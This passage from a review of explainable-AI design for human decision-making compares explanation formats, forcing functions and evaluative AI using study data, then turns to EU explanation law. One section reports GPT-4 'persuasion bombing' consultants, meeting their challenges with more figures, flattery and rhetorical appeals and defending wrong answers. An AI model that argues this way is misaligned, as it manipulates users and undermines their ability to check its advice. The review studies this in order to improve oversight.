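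*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that physicians were noticeably more likely to defer when the advice came first. But the study divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 percentage points is three or four people. The finding is a reason to test the order of advice, but it is too weak to settle whether order matters.

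### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A program produces a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change to the case that would alter the recommendation. In symbols, it looks for the case x′ that minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x), where x is the original case, f is the model and d is a measure of distance.

Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan, and a counterfactual explanation tells the lender that it would have recommended approval if the applicant had been in her job for twelve months instead of eleven. The lender knows to check her start date first, because a small error there could reverse the advice. The lender may also conclude that one month shouldn't decide a loan. But the counterfactual leaves out every fact that wasn't changed to produce it, and a different measure of distance could have produced a different counterfactual. It also gives no direct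 evidence about whether the applicant will repay. Haag's meta-analysis found no advantage for counterfactuals over other forms of explanation.

A contrastive explanation gives reasons for one answer over another. It can show that a reason fits both answers equally well, which a one-sided explanation tends to hide. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research as showing that contrastive explanations reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. This makes sense, since someone who reads a good argument for each answer has less reason to accept either.

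Physicians already use a contrastive form, the differential diagnosis, which lists possible diagnoses and weighs them against each other. It can expose a bad comparison between the listed diagnoses, but a long list can look complete when it isn't. For example, one case in a radiology trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many masses in her liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. GPT-4 listed five diagnoses, from metastatic carcinoma to sarcoidosis, with reasons for and against each, but left out melanoma.

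### Reasoning traces

Showing a language model's reasoning trace lets readers look for where the argument goes wrong, or for an alternative that the model considered and dropped. But the trace is often long and may not describe what produced the answer. Chen, Gao and Liang found that people who read a model's reasoning made less use of information that the model lacked.

The trial by Spitzer and colleagues is the most favourable evidence for step-by-step explanations. Its 101 American radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without advice, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

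| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses with reasons | 65% for the first listed | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step explanation produced a statistically significant gain, and radiologists who saw it also did significantly better than the other two groups with advice. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

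Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often with the step-by-step explanation as with the short answer, so there is no sign that the longer text helped them catch more errors. They followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation was wrong and 90.8% when it was right. If they had been checking the steps, they would presumably have followed the diagnosis less often when the explanation was wrong.

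The step-by-step group also received more accurate advice, because asking GPT-4 to explain its steps improved its accuracy. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanation had no significant effect. Radiologists' accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with the steps, 95.8% with the five diagnoses, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without advice. But this comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most. The steps still had an advantage in another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was correct. In the main results, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so no format produced complementary performance.

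The three formats were also less distinct than their names suggest. The short answers averaged 63 words, and the printed example includes some reasons. In the printed step-by-step explanation, the diagnosis comes first, followed by the findings that support it, so the radiologists may have read something closer to a justification of the answer than a record of how the model reached it. The trial is therefore better evidence about how to prompt GPT-4 than about whether people should see a model's reasoning.

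The 80% in the table is a reason for caution about long lists of diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people who see five named options are less likely to think of a sixth. But the format produced more wrong first diagnoses, which may have been on cases that the radiologists also found difficult.

### Separate assessments from separate data

When a model uses several kinds of data, a designer can show the model's assessment from each one alone. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this by asking 240 people whether the prices in used-car listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 made one assessment from the photographs, one from the specifications and an overall one from both. All participants saw the overall assessment, and half also saw the separate ones.

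The researchers chose the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate assessments agreed. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether the advice was right.

| Separate assessments | Accepted right advice: hidden → shown | Rejected wrong advice: hidden → shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

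When people saw the two assessments agree, they treated this as confirmation. They accepted more correct advice but caught fewer errors. Seeing the assessments disagree had almost no effect, although Mishra and colleagues had expected it to act as a warning. Both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent appraisers.

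Written explanations did little better. They raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not clearly change how often people rejected wrong advice. The most accurate group, which saw the separate assessments and explanations for all of them, was right 66.9% of the time, compared with the 75% it would have reached by accepting all the advice.

In a deployed system, disagreement among the model's partial assessments may well be a sign of error. A team can check by comparing the model's accuracy when the assessments agree with its accuracy when they disagree. If disagreement does predict errors, Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict means for the advice's reliability. They haven't tested this design.

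### Quoted sources

Some systems, like the court assistant built by Worledge and colleagues, search a set of documents, select passages and quote them alongside the answer. Quotations are the most direct way to expose a factual error, since the reader can see what the source says. They can also expose a bad inference if the passage doesn't support the claim beside it. But the reader doesn't see the passages the system didn't select, and a genuine quotation can mislead without its context.

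People use evidence when they can reach it easily. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) asked non-experts to judge factual claims and a model's verdicts on them, and varied the type of explanation, the model's certainty and whether its advice was correct. Participants consistently used the underlying evidence to check the model. They opened it less often when they also had a written explanation, though they returned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. A fluent explanation can therefore make people less likely to check the evidence that would expose its mistakes.

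Warren withheld the sources' identities, but participants still tried to infer how reliable the sources were. A display should therefore show where each quotation comes from. Otherwise a reader can confirm that someone made a claim but can't judge whether to believe it.

### Evidence without a verdict

A designer can also show the evidence without a recommendation. This is a different kind of aid, because the person has no advice to accept or reject. Jain and colleagues compared this approach with more complete explanations in a study of amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI.

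Participants judged whether sentences written by the language model Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers could show or hide each of these parts. They ran ten conditions with about 72 people in each, and focused on 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant judged only 60.5% of these correctly.

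The assistant's search results and selected quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where its verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, people were correct 61.5% of the time without help and 64.0% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Search results alone made no clear difference in either case.

Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy to about 86% when the overall verdict was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. In another condition, people saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This avoided the harm but also removed the benefit, perhaps because people ignored both arguments.

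Showing evidence may be safer because people have to draw their own conclusions from it. The assistant may also have found the right passages but misread them, in which case the reader can still interpret them correctly. But the reader still depends on the assistant's search and won't see any evidence it missed.

The result for showing evidence alone is encouraging but not strong. Of nine forms of assistance, only this one significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023), and testing nine forms will fairly often produce one such result by chance. In a later round, when many raters had more practice, evidence alone no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than those without help. The harm from showing a wrong verdict with its reasons therefore has better support than the benefit from showing evidence alone.

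### A confidence score

A confidence score estimates how likely the recommendation is to be right. Many classifiers produce one with every prediction. Jain and colleagues ran their assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and used the share of the remaining answers that gave the most common verdict as the confidence score. Producing a score takes less effort than designing an explanation, but the score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that recommendations with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

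A confidence score doesn't give the reader a premise to check. A doctor who sees "60%" can't tell whether the problem is a blurred image, an unusual disease or a missing test result. The score can still show where checking is worthwhile. If it is calibrated, someone who is right 70% of the time on similar cases has reason to question advice at 60% and less reason to override advice at 95%.

Low confidence scores don't always keep people from relying too much on advice. In the study by Jain and colleagues, showing the verdict alone caused no significant overreliance, but showing it with the confidence score did, even though every score was 62% or lower. In the study by Khanna and colleagues, by contrast, seeing percentages gave students some protection against overreliance.

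An organisation can also use the score to decide which cases people should judge, without relying on them to interpret it. On all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, it was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. If people take over only those sentences, the overall gain is

(280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points,

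which gives 89.3%. This beats both the assistant alone and the raters alone, who were right 80.6% of the time on the full set by majority vote. Nobody had to read an explanation.

When raters were given evidence to help them, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Part of this gain may have come from practice, because these raters took part later and many could have done the task before. In the last round, the combined accuracy was 90.3% with practised raters who had no help. An explanation that takes time to build and read should therefore have to outperform a well-calibrated score, including one used only to decide who judges which case.

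### Errors that each form can expose

The table assumes the reader knows the subject and takes the time to look. For forms that describe the model's behaviour, it also assumes the description is faithful. In the trials above, readers often missed errors the display could have revealed.

| Form | A false fact | An irrelevant reason | A missing consideration | A bad inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
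| Feature weights | If it shows the values used | Yes | If an important item has no weight | If a weight points the wrong way |
| Heat map | No | If the region is clearly irrelevant | If an important region is unmarked | No |
| Highlighted text | If the marked words state it | Yes | If important words are unmarked | Rarely |
| Similar cases | Rarely | If the cases are alike only in trivial ways | If the current case differs in an important way | If the display includes the model's past errors |
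| Counterfactual | It shows which fact to check first | If a trivial change reverses the advice | Rarely | If the change should have had the opposite effect |
| Contrastive reasons | Yes | Yes, if a reason fits both answers | Only among the answers listed | If the comparison is explicit |
| Written rationale | Yes | Yes | Only if the reader thinks of it | If the text states the step |
| Reasoning trace | Yes | Yes | If the model raised it and dropped it | If the trace includes the step |
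| Quoted sources | Yes, if the source is reliable | Yes | Only if the reader looks beyond the quotation | If the source doesn't support the claim |
| Evidence without a verdict | Yes, if the source is reliable | The reader decides what is relevant | Only if the reader notices a gap | The reader draws the inference |
| Confidence score | No | No | No | No |

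## Arranging the decision so that people check

People can miss an error even when the display contains a clue to it, because they have already made up their minds or don't read the display. A designer can address this without changing the explanation, by choosing what people do before the advice appears, which cases come with reasons, and what people must do before accepting the advice. These measures take time and sometimes make people like the system less. Most of them also lead people to reject more correct advice, so whether they are worth using depends on how often the model is wrong.

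### Deciding first, asking and waiting

Medicine and aviation use checklists and time-outs to interrupt a quick judgment at the moment of decision. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, built three of them into a decision aid:

- People decided alone, then saw the advice with its explanation and could change their answer. Disagreement was supposed to make them curious about the model's reasons.
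- The advice and explanation appeared only when people clicked a button, on the theory that people attend more closely to what they have asked for.
- People waited 30 seconds for the advice, which gave them time to form an answer of their own.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated model identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In other conditions, people got no advice, or saw the advice and explanation at once, as is conventional. The table averages the results separately for the conventional designs and the forcing designs.

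| | No advice | Conventional | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, advice wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Called the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the advice was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no advice. Accuracy rose on the quarter of meals with wrong advice but hardly changed overall, so it must have fallen on the other meals, and the averages imply a drop there from about 72% to 67%. If both effects stayed the same size, forcing would lower overall accuracy for any model that was right more than about 79% of the time. That threshold is rough because it comes from small differences between averages, but it shows why forcing people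 to think about every case can lower accuracy when the model is good.

People liked the forcing designs somewhat less, though only the difference in how complex they found them was statistically significant. Participants who trusted the system more, or wanted to use it more, did worse when the advice was wrong. A team that chooses a design by user ratings may therefore choose the one with which people catch the fewest errors.

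Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, to see who benefited. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. Among people low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think. But the two groups gained about equally (21 and 17 points) on the simpler step of choosing what to remove, so the difference may appear only when finding the right answer takes more work.

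The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so a designer can choose among them on practical grounds. A 30-second wait on each of 40 cases a day takes 20 minutes, and people may spend it looking at something else. Participants in the experiment also saw a message that the AI was processing the image, which was untrue. Staff who discovered such a trick in a real system would have reason to distrust the rest of it. More time alone also doesn't make people better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), longer deliberation was associated with rejecting more wrong advice but also more right advice.

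Unlike a delay, a question can direct people's attention to something in particular. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI wrote a plan and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, others considered "what if" questions about how changing a key step would affect the result, and a third group did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load, while the combination may have been ineffective or even harmful. Yet participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful. Unlike a diagnosis, a writing plan has no single right answer, but the result fits the idea that people catch errors by testing premises.

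### What deciding first can and cannot do

Asking people to decide before they see the model's recommendation can help because people who see it straight away tend to anchor on it and adjust too little. It also creates a record of what they thought before the model influenced them. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, review earlier studies and find that deciding first reduces overreliance on wrong advice. However, radiologists who had already committed to a reading made less use of the model's advice even when the model was more accurate than they were.

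People may find it especially hard to give up an answer when something seems to confirm it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which teams of experienced players agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations. When one system gave the same wrong answer as a team, the team did not adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon wrong answers. Every team answered first, so the tournaments can't show that answering first made teams stubborn. The results do suggest that an aid should respond to a person's first answer with something specific enough to test it.

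Deciding first isn't enough to prevent persuasion. All of Chen, Gao and Liang's participants decided first, and the model's reasoning still swayed them. The dermatology experiments described earlier found no clear effect of order on final accuracy.

An organisation can go further and never show the first person the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) tests a procedure in which a person and a model judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. The procedure outperformed showing people the model's advice on all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation. It also did better in almost all comparisons where the advice came with an explanation.

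In the flu example from the beginning, if the doctor is right in 70% of cases and the model in 80%, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 62 cases in 100 and are right about 56 of them. A second doctor who is also right 70% of the time decides the other 38 and gets about 27 right. The total is about 83 correct, three more than the model alone, but this takes 38 extra consultations. Doctors tend to find the same cases difficult, so the real gain could be smaller. Still, the procedure is more accurate than giving people advice and an explanation, because nobody has to tell good advice from bad, which people do poorly.

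### Evidence about the person's own hypotheses

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that cognitive forcing only postpones the recommendation. When the explanation appears, it still supports the model's answer and gives little help with evaluating any other. He proposes evaluative AI, in which the system normally makes no recommendation. The person names a hypothesis, and the system gives the evidence for and against it. The person can then name a rival hypothesis and compare the two.

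Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions in seven categories. It highlights the three most likely categories without ranking them. When a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's place on the back, its colour, its scarring and its occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour). This could help even a doctor with a strong first impression. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who did best quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

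To build such a system, Le and colleagues used the weight of evidence, which for a hypothesis h and a fact x is

log [P(x given h) ÷ P(x given not h)].

Suppose 60% of expensive houses are new but only 20% of other houses are. Being new has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "expensive". A fact that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, so this measure discounts reasons that fit every answer.

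In a test of the idea, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was right about six of them. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not which price it referred to. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation.

| What people saw | Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | Gave another answer when it was right |
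|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, recommendation hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence about all three prices | 53% | 24% |

Hiding the recommendation was enough to make people agree less often with the model's errors, but they also needed to see the evidence on the alternatives to make good use of the model when it was right. People who saw all the evidence also scored best on a measure that combines accuracy with confidence.

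These results probably make the design look better than it would in practice, because few organisations would deploy a model that is wrong half the time. Compared with the conventional display, showing evidence on all three prices lowered the share of correct decisions by 6.6 points when the model was right and raised it by at most 20.6 points when the model was wrong. At those rates, the design would produce fewer correct decisions with any model that was right more than about 76% of the time. That threshold is close to the one for the forcing designs, perhaps by coincidence, and both suggest that such designs suit the cases on which a model is least reliable.

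Evidence can also mislead people when it comes without a recommendation. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Every participant whose reasons the researchers studied chose medium, but the right answer was high. A person can only avoid this mistake by knowing something that the display doesn't show.

### Does weighing the evidence take too long?

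Miller largely accepts the objection that people with a queue of cases won't have time for evaluative AI. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, and admits that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study that adopts his approach, also notes that the approach takes more mental effort and that people may prefer the ease of a recommendation.

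Two experiments disagree on whether the way advice is presented changes how long people take. In Le and colleagues' experiment, all three groups took about 18 minutes, but everyone had to divide 100 points among three house prices, which may have hidden any difference in reading time. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Over 40 decisions, that adds 13 minutes.

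The extra time did not make people more accurate in Benk and Miller's experiment. They argue that it had another benefit. They calculated each person's criterion, the amount of evidence the person needs before saying "yes, the theme is there":

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the rate of correct yeses, F the rate of false ones, and z converts a rate into a score on the normal curve. A positive c means that the person is reluctant to say yes. Compared with people who had no AI, those who saw a recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower, and those who also saw an explanation had one 0.34 lower. People who explored evidence without a recommendation didn't differ significantly from those with no AI.

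Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because overall accuracy doesn't reveal it. Whether it is harmful depends on the task. The baseline criterion was 1.16, so people without AI were already very reluctant to say yes, and lowering the criterion means fewer missed themes as well as more false alarms. The shift should worry an investigator identifying suspects, but a doctor screening for a treatable cancer might welcome it. The participants were members of the public who differed in how much they knew about such puzzles, so the claim that experts are equally susceptible should be treated with caution.

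Miller is an author of both experiments, and neither tested professionals doing their own work. There is some evidence that evaluative AI makes people agree less often with wrong advice, but so far little evidence that it improves decisions when the model is accurate.

### Explaining only some of the advice

A designer can show explanations selectively to try to keep their benefit and avoid some of their harm. Khanna and colleagues estimate what this would achieve for the medical students in their experiment. Under one policy, the system explains its advice only when the model's confidence is above a threshold. Under another, it explains its advice only to students whose own first answers are less accurate than the median. All students still see the recommendation.

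Khanna and colleagues only simulated these policies, by recombining results from students who had seen explanations for every case or for none. They compared each policy with an ideal system that explains only correct advice, which they say raises accuracy by 6.3 percentage points.

| Simulated policy | Gain reported, in points | Share of the ideal | Gain averaged over all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
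| Explain everything | 3.3 | 52% | 3.3 |
| Explain when the model is confident | 4.4 | 70% | 2.3 |
| Explain to less accurate students | 4.7 | 75% | 2.3 |

The last column gives corrected gains. The reported gains for the selective policies cover only the decisions that came with an explanation, which is about half of them. The other half gain nothing, so over all decisions both policies do worse than explaining everything. The reported ideal is also too high, because an explanation that adds 6.3 points only when the advice is right, which is 73% of the time, adds 4.6 points on average. Explaining everything would achieve 72% of this corrected ideal, and the selective policies about half.

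Khanna and colleagues' figures show why withholding explanations from the better students doesn't help. Students who were accurate and confident gained 2.3 points on average from explanations. Only those who were accurate but unsure lost, by 0.7 points. Withholding explanations from that group alone would raise the overall average by less than half a point, and the system would first have to identify those students. The model's confidence was also almost no help in predicting which explanations would mislead, because above the confidence threshold the model was right 74.4% of the time, hardly more than its usual 73.4%.

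Selective display could still work with a better-calibrated model, but a trial would have to test whether people read a meaning into a missing explanation, which the simulation leaves out. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) lists several reasons why a system might withhold advice, including its own uncertainty, the difficulty of the task and the characteristics of the user. Someone who doesn't know which reason applies can't tell whether the system is unsure or has judged them able to decide without help. A safer use of the confidence score may be to show staff the conventional display when the model is reliable and require them to weigh the alternatives when it isn't.

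### When people would rather not see the reasons

Showing explanations on request relies on people asking for them when they need them. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they will. Participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Some explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the profit-maximising recommendation.

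When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, because it let them follow profitable advice without learning the reasons for it. The avoidance faded when the explanations seemed purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, so people weren't simply saving effort. If an organisation pays staff by results and shows explanations only on request, staff may rarely open the ones most likely to trouble them. If it wants them to notice an improper reason, it should display that reason automatically.

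In a second experiment, people also undervalued explanations that would have complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. Chan attributes this to a failure of contingent reasoning, which means working out in advance what one would do in each possible situation. Suppose a lender knows that an applicant has just signed a permanent contract, and a model predicts default. If the explanation cites her short employment history, the contract resolves that concern and the lender should probably approve the loan. If it cites missed payments, the contract matters much less. The explanation is valuable because the lender would act differently in the two cases, but to recognize that value, the lender has to imagine both cases before opening the explanation. A prompt such as "Do you know anything about this applicant's work that isn't in the file?" could spare people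 that step, though Chan's experiment didn't test one.

### Asking the adviser questions

Chatting with the model seems a natural way to check its advice, since the person can ask about whatever the explanation left out. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an MIT Sloan article by Walsh, describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants tried this. They had to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment, with help from GPT-4, now several generations old. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the replies.

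When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 first produced more figures and details to support it. If they persisted, its replies offered apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion. Further challenges brought a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to rapport. Its defence of an answer became more forceful as the consultants pushed harder, even when the answer was wrong.

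This study recorded conversations but didn't compare them with the work of consultants who checked in some other way, so it can't show how many decisions the dialogue made worse. Newer models may also behave differently. But a model that changes its answer when challenged would be no more useful, because a user who was wrong could get it to drop a right answer. In either case the reply depends on how the user challenges the model, so whether it changes its answer is weak evidence about the advice.

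Kate Kellogg and her colleagues suggest training staff to recognise persuasive tactics, asking for neutral answers, checking facts outside the chat, and having a second AI system criticise the first. Neutral wording alone is unlikely to be enough, because neutral explanations were at least as persuasive as exaggerated ones in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. Checking facts outside the chat is the strongest of the four suggestions because it provides evidence that the model didn't write.

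The kind of question a person asks the model also matters. "Are you sure?" tends to prompt a justification of the earlier answer. "Which line of the record gives the date of the blood test?" has an answer that the person can look up, just as physicians could check the answers MYCIN gave when they typed HOW. A person can at least request the other side by asking "What is the best argument for fenofibrate?", and can do so in a new conversation, where the model has no earlier answer to justify.

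### A review screen from first judgment to recorded reason

The sequence below applies these findings to the patient with high triglycerides. The times are invented and include only the time the screen adds to reading the case.

| Step | What the physician does | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses a drug and states a confidence | 10 seconds |
| 2 | Sees the model's recommendation | 5 seconds |
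| 3 | Reads the evidence for and against both drugs | 40 seconds |
| 4 | Names the claim that the recommendation most depends on, and checks it | 30 seconds |
| 5 | Makes a final choice and records the reason | 15 seconds |

The physician, thinking of pancreatitis, chooses fenofibrate with 60% confidence. The screen then shows that the model recommends atorvastatin. If the two had agreed and the model had been confident, the physician could have accepted with a click after 15 seconds. Because they disagree, the screen goes on to step 3. It lists the earlier heart attack and the LDL value above target as reasons for atorvastatin, and the drug's weaker effect on triglycerides as a reason against it. It lists the triglyceride level of 5.9 as a reason for fenofibrate, and the drug's weaker effect on LDL as a reason against it. Each reason links to the line in the record it comes from.

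In step 4, the physician picks out the rule that statins come first, opens the guideline, and must say whether the rule holds for this patient. If the guideline makes an exception for triglycerides this high, the physician keeps fenofibrate and records "the rule does not apply to this patient". If there is no exception, they might accept atorvastatin and record that they checked. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment with a simpler check at this point, in which people had to select the features that the AI's explanation had highlighted. That check shows whether people read the explanation, but not whether they judged it.

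The screen asks for a reason whether the person accepts or overrides the advice. If only overrides needed one, accepting would be quicker, and people at the end of a long shift would learn to accept. Asking for reasons probably changes the decisions as well as documenting them. Le and colleagues expected this, so they collected written reasons from separate participants. A short list of options (a fact is wrong, a reason doesn't apply, something is missing, I know something the model doesn't) keeps the step to 15 seconds and lets the team count how often each kind of flaw turns up.

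The full sequence adds 100 seconds and the short route adds 15. If 30% of cases need the full sequence, the average is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 15 = 40.5 seconds, or 27 minutes for 40 cases. Suppose the full sequence corrects a wrong decision in one of every 20 cases that go through it. Physicians would review about 67 cases to find 20 that need it, so each corrected decision would take 45 minutes of their time, before subtracting any right decisions that the full sequence turns wrong. That could be reasonable for choosing a cancer treatment but far too long for sorting routine correspondence.

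The short route misses mistakes that the physician and the model both make, because cases where their answers match get no further check. The team can send a small random sample of these cases through the full sequence. This adds little work, and over a few months the team would learn how often matching answers are wrong.

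## Explanations required by law and explanations that help a colleague

An organisation that records a reason for every decision, as the physician does on the review screen, may want to send the same text to the person the decision affects. The law requires many lenders and public bodies to give that person an explanation. But a refused applicant reads the explanation after the decision and can only challenge the outcome, while a loan officer reading the model's advice can still change it. An authority investigating the lender is a third reader with different needs.

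| | Person affected | Authority or court | Colleague who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it arrives | Usually after the decision | During an inspection or dispute | Before the decision |
| What it must contain | The main reasons and the personal data used, in plain language | Enough detail to reconstruct what happened | Evidence for checking the advice, with sources and dates |
| What the reader can do | Correct the data, object, contest the decision | Order disclosure or correction, or impose a penalty | Accept the advice, reject it or find out more |
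| What counts as success | The person understands the decision and could challenge it | The authority can tell whether the organisation obeyed the law | More decisions are correct |

An explanation to an applicant can succeed without changing anything, because she may read it, find it accurate and give up. If an explanation to a loan officer never changes a decision, it only takes up the officer's time.

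The purposes also differ in how much they depend on faithfulness. An applicant can't contest the real grounds for a refusal if the lender gives her plausible but invented ones. For the officer, as Fok and Weld argue, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets the officer check the advice.

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

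Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to tell people that it makes such decisions, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Since this notice normally comes before any decision, it can only be general. Article 15 lets the person request the same information later, along with a copy of their data, so a refused applicant can use Article 15 to ask about her own case.

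In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, settled what the answer must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment the operator had relied on.

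An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then declined to act, saying the company had done enough, although it had told CK nothing more. When she challenged this, a second court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals behind those values. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's answer.

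The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must show them which of their data the system used. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. But the national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The expert's list would therefore suit an auditor better than it would suit CK.

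The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years after the first court had ruled for her, and the case then returned to Vienna. The delay was extreme, but the order of events is typical, with the operator refusing the contract long before anyone explained why.

These rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but adding a loan officer's signature may not be enough to avoid them. Under the court's earlier SCHUFA judgment (2023), as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises it, an automated credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company sold to another, but much the same problem arises when an officer approves whatever an in-house model recommends.

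The EU's 2026 amendments to its AI law did not change the GDPR. They were part of a package that the European Commission published in November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Another part proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22, so a lender should check the wording in force before relying on that article.

### The AI Act and its new dates

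The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. In the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider is the organisation that develops a system and the deployer is the one that uses it. Three of the Act's articles concern explanation.

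| Article | What it requires | Start date for credit models |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider makes the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and supplies instructions | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision to an affected person who asks | Apparently 2 August 2026 |

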